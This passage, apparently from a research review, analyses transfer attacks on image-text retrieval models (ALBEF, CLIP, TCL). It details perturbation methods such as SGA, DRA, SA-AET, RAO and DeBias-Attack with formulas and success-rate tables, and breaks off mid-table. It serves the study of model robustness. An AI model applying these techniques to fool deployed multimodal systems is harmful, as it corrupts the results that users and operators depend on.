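Work on image classifiers offers some support for the idea that the kind of variety matters. In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong answer, and found that geometric transformations largely duplicate one another, as do colour transformations, while the two groups have little in common. An attacker who already rotates the picture may therefore gain more from changing its colours than from another geometric change.

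Too much variety can also reduce transfer. In *GLEAM*, Liu, Ouyang and Cui (2025) attribute poor transfer to insufficient augmentation and warp the image using a grid of control points. They report that the success rate of attacks transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT peaked at 86.66% with a 30 by 30 grid. Coarser grids did worse, and a 40 by 40 grid lowered success slightly to 85.32%.

Averaging over more transformations cannot remove all of the source model's influence, because every copy still passes through that model. If a peculiarity of the model shifts all the copies in the same direction, the shift remains in the average. Sampling pictures nearer the clean image, as Gao and colleagues do, would reduce the shift but not cancel it.

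### Input transformations in the 2026 attacks

Early attempts to borrow transformations from attacks on image classifiers were disappointing. Lu and colleagues added random resizing and padding (DIM) to Co-Attack. Success in text retrieval rose from 15.21% to 22.23% on TCL but fell from 77.16% to 47.03% on ALBEF, the source model. Adding DIM to Sep-Attack lowered success on all three target models. Lu and colleagues concluded that such methods are of little use in image-text attacks unless the attacker also accounts for the many matches between pictures and captions. The large fall on ALBEF suggests that the attacker, with a budget of 2/255 and ten steps, may also have been unable to find a perturbation that worked on all the resized and padded copies.

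Two attacks from 2026 make much greater use of transformations, with a larger budget of 8/255. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SADCA, which alternates between altering the caption and the picture for five rounds, with ten picture steps in each. Each update moves the altered input away from its matching partners and towards 20 randomly chosen items that do not match.

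At each step of the attack on the picture, the attacker makes ten copies of it. For each copy, the attacker crops a region that covers 40% to 80% of the picture, resizes it and applies a random change such as a rotation, flip or shift in brightness. The crops make different parts of the scene prominent. The attacker also joins pairs of altered captions into longer ones that describe more of the scene at once.

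Li and colleagues also tested SGA with and without SA-Attack's block-wise transformations, running each version for 10 and 50 steps. Here they applied the transformations in the picture step, so the transformations directly shaped the pixel changes. The table gives R@1 success on Flickr30K with ALBEF as the source model. Text retrieval is before the slash and image retrieval is after it.

| Attack | Steps | ALBEF (source) | TCL | CLIP-CNN |
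|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 10 | 99.90 / 99.93 | 87.88 / 88.05 | 39.59 / 49.78 |
| SGA | 50 | 100 / 100 | 84.19 / 84.50 | 36.53 / 45.18 |
| SGA with transformations | 10 | 99.90 / 99.79 | 94.10 / 94.21 | 53.77 / 61.23 |
| SGA with transformations | 50 | 100 / 100 | 99.37 / 99.02 | 54.79 / 60.99 |

Some of the clearest evidence for the uniformity view comes from running SGA for longer with and without the transformations. Without them, the longer run lowered attack success on both targets while success on the source stayed at its ceiling, which is the pattern of attack overfitting. When the transformations were included, the longer run raised success on TCL by about 5 points and barely changed it on CLIP-CNN. In text retrieval, extra steps without the transformations reduced transfer to every target for all four source models.

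An attack can also avoid this loss without transformations. SA-AET, an earlier attack in Li and colleagues' comparison, benefited from 50 steps even without them. The extra steps raised its text-retrieval success rate from 55.58% to 60.61% when examples made on ALBEF were used against CLIP-ViT.

Li and colleagues tested whether the kind of transformation matters by keeping SADCA's alternating updates and using other transformation methods in place of its crops and joined captions. The table gives attack success in text retrieval at R@1.

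| Transformation | ALBEF to TCL | ALBEF to CLIP-ViT | CLIP-ViT to ALBEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding (DIM) | 94.73% | 73.37% | 49.95% |
| Different operation on each block (SIA) | 99.58% | 70.55% | 77.69% |
| Shuffled and rotated blocks (BSR) | 98.74% | 77.30% | 79.35% |
| SADCA's crops and joined captions | 98.52% | 81.10% | 87.07% |

The choice of transformation makes a difference of up to 37 points, but the ranking depends on the models. Simple resizing and padding did slightly better than the block-wise operations when attacks were transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, but far worse from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF. SADCA's advantage may also come partly from its joined captions, since the other methods change only the image.

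SADCA still transferred better as Li and colleagues increased the number of copies, and they chose ten as a compromise between performance and computation. This differs from the flat result for SA-Attack, perhaps because SADCA's copies affect the pixel changes and vary in more ways.

If the best transformations differ between models, an attacker could try to learn which ones to use. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for image classifiers with a method that selects combinations of operations from a pool. *Transform to Transfer* (2026) applies a similar idea to image-text models. Its attack, TTA, learns combinations that maximise input diversity. TTA also reduces overfitting with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points on a path between a reference image and the current one, so the update depends less on the gradient at any single point.

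*Transform to Transfer* reports that when attacks were transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, TTA had a 92.27% success rate in text retrieval at R@1, compared with 36.69% for SGA and 53.25% for LSSA, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison. At R@10, the rates were 78.66% for TTA, 14.13% for SGA and 25.81% for LSSA. TTA therefore usually pushed every correct caption out of the top ten, while the older attacks mostly moved them down a few places. Its R@1 rate is also far above what changing a single word achieves, so most of its success must come from the changes to the image.

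These totals do not separate the gain from the learned transformations from the gain due to integrated gradients. The same is true of SADCA, which combines its transformations with a new way of alternating between picture and caption. Neither attack is consistently better. In text retrieval at R@1, TTA did better than SADCA when transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT (92.27% to 81.10%), but worse from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF (81.02% to 87.07%).

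## The view that the guidance carries the source model's own bias

Attacks may also transfer poorly because their guidance carries the source model's bias. A perturbation computed on the source model may exploit that model's quirks, and a word then chosen to suit the altered image, as in SGA's last stage, may exploit the same quirks. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2025), in *MAA*, also attribute weak transfer to features and regions specific to one model, particularly in the image.

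### DRA's triangle of pictures

Gao and colleagues try to reduce this dependence on the source model with an attack called DRA (Diverse Region Attack). SGA starts from the clean picture but then resizes only the current altered version. DRA keeps using the clean picture, both when changing the pixels and when choosing the final word.

At each picture step after the first, the attacker has the clean picture v, the altered picture from the previous step and the current altered picture. These are the corners of a triangle, and any point inside it is a blend of the three:

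e = a · v + b · v′(previous) + c · v′(current), where a + b + c = 1

The attacker draws five random blends and uses the gradient at each one to compute a trial step for the pixels. In text-guided selection, the attacker adds each trial step to the current picture and keeps the blend whose step moves that picture furthest from the text on the source model. The attacker then resizes the chosen blend to five sizes, as in SGA, and uses their combined gradient to update the current picture. When a and b are zero, the procedure reduces to SGA's.

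Blending in some of the clean picture weakens the perturbation before the attacker computes the gradient. Suppose a pixel is eight colour levels above its original value in both altered pictures. In a blend with 10% of the clean picture, it is 7.2 levels above. The attacker still computes the gradient with the source model, but on a slightly less altered picture.

Text-guided selection may work against the aim of reducing dependence on the source model, because the attacker uses that model to judge the blends. Gao and colleagues found that, on all four standard models, the current altered picture typically made up 60% to 85% of a chosen blend, and the clean picture only about 5% to 15%.

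For the final caption, DRA uses the weighted sum of three losses mentioned earlier:

t″ = argmax [ λ · J(v, t″) + μ · J(v′(final), t″) + ν · J(v′(previous), t″) ]

J is the source model's loss, which is higher when the picture and caption match less well. Gao and colleagues set λ to 0.6 and the other two weights to 0.2 each, so the clean picture has much more influence on the final word than on the pixels.

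Gao and colleagues also removed each change in turn, using ALBEF as the source model. Removing the triangle reduced transfer to TCL more, while removing the new caption objective reduced transfer to the CLIP models more. This fits the bias explanation, since a word that exploits ALBEF's quirks should lose more of its effect on a model that differs more from ALBEF.

Their direct measure of overfitting is harder to interpret. It estimates how much information a network's weights store, which can indicate how well an ordinary trained network will generalise. For SGA's pictures, the measure fell at first and then rose sharply as the attack continued, but it stayed low for DRA's. However, the attacker changes the picture, not the weights, so it is unclear how a measure of the weights relates to overfitting in the picture.

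### How much weight the clean picture needs

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the attacker switched from the more damaging caption, B, to A. On the source model, A's similarity fell from 0.60 with the clean picture to 0.00 with the altered one, while B's rose from 0.30 to 0.81.

Let λ be the weight on the clean picture, with the rest on the altered one. (This treats DRA's last two altered pictures as identical.) The weighted similarities are:

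A: 0.60λ + 0.00(1 − λ) = 0.60λ

B: 0.30λ + 0.81(1 − λ) = 0.81 − 0.51λ

The attacker wants the lower value, so the attacker returns to B when 0.81 − 0.51λ is less than 0.60λ, which happens when λ exceeds about 0.73.

| Weight on the clean picture (λ) | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SGA) | 0.00 | 0.81 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.56 | A |
| 0.6 (DRA) | 0.36 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.40 | B |
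| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | B |

DRA's weight of 0.6 would not be enough here. A's advantage against the altered picture is 0.81, while B's advantage against the clean one is 0.30, so the clean picture needs 2.7 times as much weight as the altered one. If the two advantages were equal, any weight above 0.5 would be enough.

A high weight can also be a mistake. If the target shares enough of the source model's peculiarity, word A does more damage, but an attacker relying on the clean picture would discard it.

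### SA-AET's smaller triangle and reduced embeddings

*Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2024) extends DRA in an attack called SA-AET. The attack keeps DRA's caption objective and its weights but restricts which blends the attacker can use to change the picture.

SA-AET divides the triangle into six smaller ones, according to which corner is nearest and which is second nearest. With ALBEF as the source, transfer was best for blends nearest to the clean picture and second nearest to the previous altered one. It was worst for blends nearest to the previous altered picture and second nearest to the current one. SA-AET therefore samples only from the best region, where the clean picture makes up more than a third of every blend and the current altered picture less than a third. This prevents the selection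 step from favouring blends made mostly of the current picture, as it did in DRA.

Jia and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument based on interaction, which measures how much the effect of changing one pixel depends on changes to others. They cite earlier findings that perturbations with less interaction transfer better. Their published formula for SA-AET should match the one for SGA when the blend consists only of the current picture, but it does not. Repeating their approximation gives the following interaction after t steps:

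SGA: P · t² + Q · t²(t − 1)

SA-AET: P · t² + Q · t(t − 1)[b(t − 2) + c · t]

P and Q depend on the slope and curvature of the source model's loss, and Q cannot be negative when averaged over all pairs of pixels. The shares of the previous and current altered pictures are b and c. After ten steps with b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, Q is multiplied by 306 for SA-AET and 900 for SGA, so the conclusion that SA-AET has less interaction still holds in this approximation. But the calculation uses raw gradients, whereas the attack uses only their signs. The calculation would also apply to any attack that weakened the perturbation before computing the gradient, so it does not show that bias in the guidance causes poor transfer.

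SA-AET also compares pictures and captions in a reduced space. Jia and colleagues argue that much of a picture's embedding has little to do with text. For example, some coordinates might record lighting that captions rarely mention. An attacker might then lower the source model's similarity score by changing those coordinates, without affecting what other models recognise in the scene.

To avoid this, the attacker embeds a random 40% of the test captions with the source model. The attacker then computes a basis for these embeddings using singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors. Finally, the attacker projects both the picture and caption embeddings onto the space the basis spans and compares only the projections.

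Adding the projection to DRA raised text-retrieval success at R@1 from 46.26% to 49.08% on CLIP-ViT and from 91.57% to 94.84% on TCL, with ALBEF as the source and a budget of 8/255. Results were similar with 10% to 100% of the captions. However, the formulas do not specify how many directions to discard. About 2,000 captions could easily span an embedding space with a few hundred dimensions, and projecting onto the whole space would change nothing. The source model also produces the caption embeddings, so the projection cannot correct any bias in how that model represents text.

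With both additions, success on CLIP-ViT rose to 55.58%.

### The case against a second text attack

Ren and colleagues would remove SGA's third stage. By then, the attacker has already pushed the picture away from the altered captions. They argue that separating picture and caption a second time makes them match less well on the source model, but not necessarily on other models.

They attribute the problem to redundant gradient computations on the source model, but this cannot be quite right for the word search, which tries a list of candidates and compares their scores. The overfitting more likely comes from selection. When the attacker keeps the lowest-scoring of ten words, that word may score low partly because of a quirk in the source model, and this is more likely when the altered picture exploits such quirks. Stage 1 makes a similar selection, so removing stage 3 reduces the dependence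 on the source model but does not eliminate it.

In the worked example, removing stage 3 leads to the same choice of word as setting λ to 1, because the attacker keeps the word chosen against the clean picture. If DRA and SA-AET already remove some of the bias by using the clean picture, removing the stage should help them less. Ren and colleagues' tests are consistent with this, since removing it clearly helped SGA but had mixed effects on the other two.

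Ren and colleagues also reversed the two remaining stages of their attack, SimVLA, so that the attacker first changes the picture, guided by the clean captions, and then chooses the words using the altered picture. The table shows text-retrieval success at R@1 with ALBEF as the source model.

| Target | Caption first | Picture first |
|---|---|---|
| TCL | 63.65% | 62.44% |
| CLIP-CNN | 56.69% | 49.94% |
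| CLIP-ViT | 52.52% | 41.60% |

Choosing words against the altered picture lowered the score by about 11 points on CLIP-ViT but only about 1 on TCL, which has the same architecture as ALBEF. The bias explanation predicts this pattern. Ren and colleagues instead attribute it to text attacks transferring better than image attacks, which makes an already altered caption a more effective guide for altering the picture. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because reversing the order changes the guidance for both the words and the pixels.

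### Bias in the encoders

Even a clean image provides guidance that depends partly on the source model. The model does not affect the image's pixels, but the attacker compares captions with the image's embedding, which the model's image encoder produces. Similarly, the model's text encoder produces the embedding of a clean caption.

Qian, Kong and Bao (2026) argue that attacks usually rely on individual features of the other modality, which makes the adversarial examples overfit that modality's "learning preferences". For example, if the source model's text encoder gives "horse" much more importance than "beach" in a caption, an attack guided by that caption might mainly disrupt the features that represent the horse. Another model that relied more on the beach could still match the picture and caption.

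I&CA (Individual & Common feature Attack) first pushes apart the individual features within each modality, to disrupt how the model represents pictures and text separately. It then suppresses the common features that appear when the two modalities interact, to weaken how the model combines them. It also augments both pictures and captions, so that the bias of one modality is less likely to distort the common features.

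Qian and colleagues report that I&CA improves transferability by an average of 6.15% over DRA. This gain is for the whole attack, so it does not show how much the common features contribute. Augmentation alone could account for part of it, as the diversity explanation would predict.

More direct evidence of model bias comes from an experiment by Yu and colleagues. They computed perturbations on CLIP-ViT from inputs with almost no recognisable content, including random noise redrawn at each step and the average of all the pictures in the dataset. They added these perturbations to ordinary photographs and compared them with perturbations computed on those photographs.

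The perturbations from nearly meaningless inputs still worked on CLIP-ViT. They lost more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL, especially in text retrieval, than on CLIP-CNN. An attacker can therefore exploit a model's tendencies without using much of an image's content. CLIP-ViT and CLIP-CNN have different image encoders, so some of these tendencies probably come from their shared training. However, Yu and colleagues report success relative to the rate on CLIP-ViT, so their figures don't show each perturbation's absolute strength.

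Their attack, DeBias-Attack, uses such an input to estimate and reduce the bias. The attacker computes a main gradient from a perturbation made on the photograph and a reference gradient from one made on the average picture with a little noise. The attacker applies both perturbations to the same photograph before computing the gradients, then removes most of the part of the main gradient that points in the reference direction:

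corrected = main − 0.9 · [ max(main · reference, 0) / ‖reference‖² ] · reference

Suppose the main gradient is (0.8, −0.6), where the first coordinate is shared between models and the second is specific to the source. If the reference gradient is (0, −1), the corrected gradient is (0.8, −0.06), which keeps the shared part and removes nearly all of the bias. But if the reference is (0.6, −0.8), the corrected gradient is about (0.28, 0.09), which loses most of the shared part too. The method therefore depends on how well the average picture isolates the bias. The attacker also adds the ordinary gradient of the final picture back to the corrected one before each update, so some bias can return.

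DeBias-Attack gives the clean and altered pictures equal weight when choosing a word. In the worked example, the attacker would still choose A if the altered picture were at (0.8, −0.6). But if the correction moved the altered picture to about (0.95, −0.30), the average similarities would be 0.47 for A and 0.44 for B, and the attacker would choose B. Reducing the bias in the altered picture thus lowers the weight that the clean picture needs.

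In Yu and colleagues' tests, DeBias-Attack helped most when the source and target models were dissimilar. From CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, it succeeded in text retrieval 61.52% of the time, against 36.40% for SA-AET. From TCL to ALBEF, it succeeded less often than SA-AET, at 93.43% against 98.73%. Removing features specific to the source may weaken the attack when a similar target shares them, although DeBias-Attack did slightly better than SA-AET from ALBEF to TCL.

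### Agreement and disagreement with the diversity view

The bias and diversity explanations overlap. He and colleagues name the interaction between modalities and the diversity of the data as factors in transfer, and Gao and colleagues describe DRA as a way to diversify SGA. Both explanations imply that an attacker should not rely on a single altered image.

They differ on whether more copies of the altered picture help. In the worked example, the clean picture has a weight of 0.5 when it is paired with one altered picture. Adding three more altered copies lowers that weight to 0.2 and makes the wrong choice more likely. The attacker would need nearly three clean pictures for every altered one to choose B.

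A similar dilution occurs in SA-Attack, where raising the number of transformed copies of each picture from four to twelve lowers the clean picture's share of the guidance for the final word from 56% to 52%. Transfer to CLIP-ViT fell slightly with the extra copies, but this could easily be chance.

The number of blends also mattered little in DRA. Its text-retrieval success on CLIP-ViT stayed between about 45% and 46% with three to seven blends per step. In the sub-triangle tests for SA-AET, however, the location of the blends made a difference.

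However, the diversity explanation also has strong evidence, because the block-wise transformations that Li and colleagues added to SGA improved its transfer without any extra clean pictures. Sufficiently different copies of an altered picture may therefore cancel some of its bias, or at least make the perturbation depend less on that bias.

Gao and colleagues varied DRA's caption weights while keeping the same three pictures, which helps to separate the two explanations. Transfer to the CLIP models improved as they raised the clean picture's weight from 0.2 to 0.6, so the source of the guidance seems to matter even when the number of different pictures is fixed.

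## The view that the fault lies in the choice of interaction or in the optimiser

Some researchers think attackers need more or better interaction between the picture and the caption, rather than less. Others blame the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into pixel changes. They think an attacker who optimises for long enough on one model will overfit to it even without any text.

### The case for more interaction

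Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision-Language Pre-training Models through Collaborative Multimodal Interaction*, argue that attacks like SGA use too little of the information that picture and text provide about each other. They think such attacks get stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though better ones exist. Their alternative, CMI-Attack, adds two components.

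With embedding guidance, the attacker takes candidate substitutes from words whose GloVe vectors are close to the original word's, instead of from words that BERT predicts from the context. GloVe is a set of word vectors computed from how often words occur near one another in text. BERT supplies candidates only for words that GloVe lacks. As in SGA, the attacker then picks the candidate that matches the picture worst on the source model.

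Interaction enhancement carries image gradients from the text attack into the picture attack. After altering the captions, the attacker computes the gradient for the picture and stores it. The picture attack then uses momentum, with the stored gradient as its starting value:

g ← 0.9 · g + ∇L / ‖∇L‖

The stored gradient loses a tenth of its weight at each step, so about a third remains after ten steps. The attacker can repeat the text attack several times before moving on to the picture, but Fu and colleagues run it only once in their main tests. The attacker therefore chooses the words against the clean picture and never revises them. In this respect CMI-Attack has less interaction than SGA.

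The table gives the average of the text and image retrieval success rates at R@1 on Flickr30K, with ALBEF as the source model.

| Components | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 51.38% | 41.96% | 44.87% |
| Interaction enhancement | 54.10% | 42.54% | 45.49% |
| Embedding guidance | 62.19% | 47.33% | 49.54% |
| Both | 65.91% | 48.00% | 50.46% |

Embedding guidance accounts for most of the gain, but it uses GloVe vectors, which come from text alone, so it gives the attacker a better list of words without adding any link between those words and the picture. Interaction enhancement does add such a link, but by itself it brings only about 0.6 points on each CLIP model. Ordinary momentum might explain even this small gain, since Fu and colleagues found that adding momentum to SGA raised the average success rate by 3.5 points on TCL, 0.6 on CLIP-ViT and 1.7 on CLIP-CNN.

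Fu and colleagues also compared sources of substitute words within the full attack. On CLIP-ViT, the success rate in text retrieval was 41.10% with GloVe, 36.56% with BERT and 12.39% with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. Altering only the picture gave 8.96%, not far below the WordNet figure. Most of the transfer to CLIP-ViT therefore seems to depend on substitutes that change the caption's meaning. GloVe often supplies such words because it gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, such as "man" and "woman". Some of its advantage may come from captions that no longer describe the photograph.

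The best evidence for more interaction comes from repeating the text attack. Increasing the number of rounds from one to five raised the attack's success rate on text retrieval by 2.32 points on TCL and 0.94 on ALBEF. The extra rounds did not cause overfitting here, although the success rate on ALBEF had little room to rise and TCL is the target most similar to ALBEF.

### Choosing the word by its effect on the match

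Ren and colleagues think the problem is the kind of interaction rather than the amount. BERT-Attack picks the word that most affects the caption's own embedding, but in retrieval the attacker wants to move the caption away from the picture. A word can be very important to the sentence and still have little effect on how well the caption matches the picture.

Suppose a caption's embedding lies at an angle of 30 degrees to the picture's. Hiding one word moves the caption's embedding 55 degrees, past the picture's and out to 25 degrees on the other side. Hiding another moves it only 20 degrees, but directly away from the picture's, so the angle grows to 50 degrees. BERT-Attack would choose the first word because hiding it moves the embedding further, even though this slightly improves the match. An attacker who compares the captions with the picture would choose the second.

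In SimVLA, the attacker chooses which word to replace by comparing the caption with the picture. The attacker hides each word in turn and picks the one whose absence makes the caption's embedding differ most from the picture's, as measured by KL divergence. The picture's embedding is the average over four copies of the clean image, each with random noise of up to 32 colour levels. BERT then proposes substitutes for the chosen word as usual.

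Ren and colleagues tested three ways of choosing the word and left the rest of SimVLA unchanged. The table shows text retrieval success at R@1 with ALBEF as the source.

| Basis for choosing the word | TCL | CLIP-CNN | CLIP-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 61.85% | 50.18% | 42.94% |
| Average of caption and picture | 64.23% | 55.81% | 50.80% |
| Picture | 63.65% | 56.69% | 52.52% |

Choosing the word with the picture instead of the caption raised success by almost 10 points on CLIP-ViT, but by less than 2 on TCL. All three versions choose the word from clean inputs, so the difference cannot come from an altered picture guiding the choice. This is good evidence that the choice of interaction matters separately from the bias that a perturbation introduces. The source of the gain is less clear, because a better-chosen word both damages the match directly and gives the attacker a different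 caption to push the picture away from, and the test does not separate these effects.

Shen and colleagues object to choosing which word to replace before testing substitutes, because the most important word may not have the most damaging substitute. In their attack, RAO (Reorienting Adversarial Optimization), the attacker tries substitutes at every position in the caption and compares each resulting caption with the whole picture and with five overlapping crops, taken from the corners and the centre. The substitutes come from counter-fitted word vectors, which are adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart.

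RAO's altered captions, made using CLIP-ViT and used alone against TCL, succeeded 20.13% of the time in text retrieval and 40.38% in image retrieval. Without the crops, the rates were 18.65% and 38.74%. In Ren and colleagues' tests on the same pair of models, BERT-Attack reached 9.69% and 24.12%, so most of RAO's improvement over BERT-Attack probably comes from its wider search or different word list.

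### Removing words that the picture does not show

SimVLA also changes how the caption guides the picture attack. In Ren and colleagues' example, a photograph shows a dog playing with a ball, and the caption also mentions an owner who is barely visible. An attacker who pushes the picture away from the whole caption may waste part of a very small pixel budget on "owner".

To avoid this, the attacker hides each word of the altered caption in turn and finds the one that matters least to the match with the clean picture. They then delete that word from the caption that guides the picture attack, but keep it in the final adversarial caption.

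Pairs of models selected the same word to delete for about 35% to 56% of captions, compared with 9.37% for random choice. This overlap makes the deletion less likely to reflect a quirk of the source model.

However, the effect on transfer is small and inconsistent. With ALBEF as the source, deleting the word raised the attack's success rate on text retrieval from 51.49% to 52.52% on CLIP-ViT and from 63.54% to 63.65% on TCL, but lowered it from 57.18% to 56.69% on CLIP-CNN. Irrelevant words in the guidance therefore seem to explain little of the lost transfer. Deleting more than two words weakened the attack, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the loss of useful information.

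### Overfitting without text

The case for blaming the optimiser starts with attacks that involve no captions. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, ran the iterative attack I-FGSM on the image classifier ResNet-50 and tested the resulting images on Inception-v3. The success rate on Inception-v3 fell from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with twenty. Cross-modal guidance cannot have caused this drop, because the attack uses only images.

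Tao and colleagues trace part of the problem to the sign function. I-FGSM and PGD move every pixel by the same amount at each step, however small its gradient has become. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel is 1.2 colour levels above its original value, and the step size is 0.5 levels. The change to the pixel goes to 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, then alternates between 1.0 and 1.5. A step proportional to the gradient would shrink as the change approached 1.2.

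Their remedy gives each pixel a multiplier d, which starts at 1 and can never increase:

d ← min(1/|m|, previous d)

x′ ← Π[ x′ + α · d · m ]

Here m is the pixel's accumulated gradient, including momentum. If m is 2, then 4, then 1, the multiplier is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The pixel moves by α, α and 0.25α, whereas the sign method would move it by α each time.

Tao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this procedure approaches the maximum of the loss at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The proof assumes that the loss is concave (shaped like a single hill) within the permitted range, and it applies to the average of the images produced along the way. It covers only the source model's loss, and reaching that maximum more reliably would not obviously prevent overfitting to the source. The case for decaying steps therefore depends on the experiments.

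Plots of the loss on both models in the supplement to *The Power of Decaying Steps* show that I-FGSM and its version with momentum overfit, while decaying steps keep the attack stable. Attacks made on ResNet-50 with ten steps of I-FGSM succeeded against Inception-v3 18.5% of the time. Momentum accounted for most of the improvement, raising this to 36.3%, and decaying steps raised it further to 41.3%.

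Decaying steps also help image-text attacks. The table shows text retrieval success at R@1 with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps.

| Attack | ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, original | With decaying steps | CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, original | With decaying steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 38.04% | 41.35% | 21.58% | 29.30% |
| DRA | 46.63% | 49.94% | 27.95% | 34.41% |
| SA-AET | 54.23% | 60.25% | 35.97% | 42.34% |

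These gains of 3 to 8 points show that the optimiser limits transfer even when the cross-modal guidance stays the same. But the original versions use PGD without momentum, so some of the gain may come from momentum if the new versions include it. Decaying steps can also reduce transfer. When Tao and colleagues added them to MEF, a more elaborate attack on classifiers, the success rate of attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to the vision transformer ViT-B/16 fell from 65.3% to 58.7%.

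### Flat and sharp regions of the loss

Another version of the optimiser account is that an attack overfits when it ends on a sharp peak of the loss, where a slight change to the altered picture would make the loss fall steeply. The hope is that an altered picture in a flat region will withstand a slight change of model as well as a slight change to its pixels.

Suppose a target's loss surface is a copy of the source's, shifted by a distance s. With invented numbers, an attacker might find one of two peaks on the source:

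sharp peak: 10 − 8s²

flat peak: 8 − 0.5s²

On the source, where s is 0, the sharp peak gives a loss of 10 and the flat peak gives 8. On a target with a shift of 1, the sharp peak gives only 2, while the flat peak gives 7.5. An attacker who maximises the loss on the source would therefore choose the peak that transfers worse. Real models differ in more complicated ways than a shift, so this argument explains why flatness might help but doesn't prove that it does.

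To find a flat region, an attacker can maximise the lowest loss in the neighbourhood of the altered picture:

maximise over x′ [ minimum of L(x″) over pictures x″ close to x′ ]

Solving this exactly would require a separate optimisation at every step, so Ren and colleagues use an approximation called MIM-PGIA. At each step, the attacker adds random noise to four copies of the picture and uses earlier gradients to move each copy to a point where the loss is probably lower. The attacker then averages the gradients at these points and adds momentum. This move towards lower loss must be small, because a large one would undo the progress of earlier steps.

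The table shows how much this optimiser changed text retrieval success at R@1, with ALBEF as the source and a budget of 2/255.

| Attack | CLIP-ViT, without | CLIP-ViT, with | TCL, without | TCL, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimVLA | 50.67% | 52.52% | 59.43% | 63.65% |
| SGA | 32.39% | 34.11% | 45.84% | 47.79% |
| DRA | 36.69% | 35.45% | 48.16% | 50.16% |
| SA-AET | 37.81% | 38.16% | 54.69% | 55.95% |

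Most of the gains are under 2 points, and DRA did slightly worse on CLIP-ViT. Flatness may not be the cause of these gains, since the optimiser also adds momentum and averages over noisy copies. In Fu and colleagues' tests, momentum alone raised SGA's text retrieval success by 0.61 points on CLIP-ViT and 3.58 on TCL, a similar improvement overall.

The flatness argument has much stronger support from tests on image classifiers. MEF comes from the same research as MIM-PGIA and also seeks flat regions. In Tao and colleagues' tests from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, it succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 36.3% for momentum alone. MEF also averages over sampled points, so flatness may not explain the whole difference. Those tests used a budget of 16/255, eight times larger than in Ren and colleagues' tests. When each colour value can change by only two levels, an attacker may find few flat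 regions, and the altered words already account for much of the attack's effect on CLIP.

### Widening the search with past gradients

Shen and colleagues attribute overfitting to a search that is too narrow. An ordinary attacker always follows the current gradient on the source model, which may lead to a poor solution. RAO's attacker keeps the gradients from all earlier steps and mixes them with random weights to find other directions:

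candidate direction = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ, where the weights add up to 1

At each step, the attacker makes five mixtures with positive weights and five with weights drawn from a normal distribution, which can be negative. Negative weights allow directions outside the range of the earlier gradients, but they can also produce extreme mixtures. For example, weights of 0.6 and −0.5 become 6 and −5 once the attacker scales them to add up to 1.

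The attacker takes a trial step in each direction and keeps the candidates that give a higher loss than the clean picture. Candidates pass this test easily after the first few steps, because the current altered picture already has a far higher loss than the clean one. The attacker then computes a sign update at the current picture and at each remaining candidate, adds the updates together and clips the result to the budget.

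Adding the updates makes the steps much larger. If all ten candidates remain, the attacker adds eleven updates of 0.5/255. When eight of them agree on the direction for a pixel, the pixel can move from its original value to the 2/255 limit in one step. RAO may therefore benefit from larger steps and extra gradient computations as well as from new directions.

The ablation, in which Shen and colleagues removed parts of the attack one after another, covers transfer from CLIP-ViT to TCL.

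| Version of RAO | Text retrieval | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 33.83% | 53.00% |
| Picture attack only | 13.91% | 18.71% |
| Picture attack without mixed gradients | 11.59% | 16.60% |
| Picture attack without mixed gradients or input transformations | 5.27% | 9.12% |

Mixing past gradients added a little over 2 points to the picture attack, while the input transformations added 6 to 7. The search for new directions therefore helps transfer but accounts for a small part of RAO's success on this pair.

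### RAO's proposition on interaction between pixels

Shen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, like the one for SA-AET, that RAO should transfer better because it reduces interaction between perturbation units (parts of the image perturbation, such as individual pixels).

With P and Q defined as before, an ordinary attack has the same interaction after t steps as SGA, while a simplified version of RAO halves the term in Q:

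simplified RAO: P · t² + Q · t²(t − 1)/2

After ten steps, the multiplier of Q is 450 instead of 900, so simplified RAO has less interaction.

The proof uses a simplified attack that leaves out the sign function, the gradient scaling and the clipping to the budget, although these largely determine how far each pixel moves. It also leaves out the selection of candidates and the sum over several updates.

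A more serious problem is that the proof replaces the random mixtures with a plain average of all past perturbations. If the gradient barely changes, the perturbation before the tenth step is nine steps long, and the average of the past perturbations is 4.5 steps long. The interaction falls because the proof computes the next gradient at this shorter perturbation. But RAO's attacker adds the trial step to the current perturbation, so a typical candidate is about ten steps long. If the attacker computed every gradient at such a candidate, the same approximation would multiply Q by 1,100, giving more interaction than the ordinary attack. The proposition therefore does not explain why RAO transfers well.

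The proof also does not apply to cross-modal guidance, because it holds the text fixed and covers only interactions between pixels. It therefore cannot show whether the altered image and caption have become too dependent on each other.

### Correcting the direction of each update

DeBias-Attack also changes the optimiser. It removes most of the main gradient's component along a reference gradient. Yu and colleagues train the reference perturbation to affect the photograph's embedding differently from the main perturbation, so that the two do not follow the same path.

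Yu and colleagues varied the strength of the correction with ALBEF as the source. The table shows text retrieval success at R@1 with a budget of 8/255.

| Share removed | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
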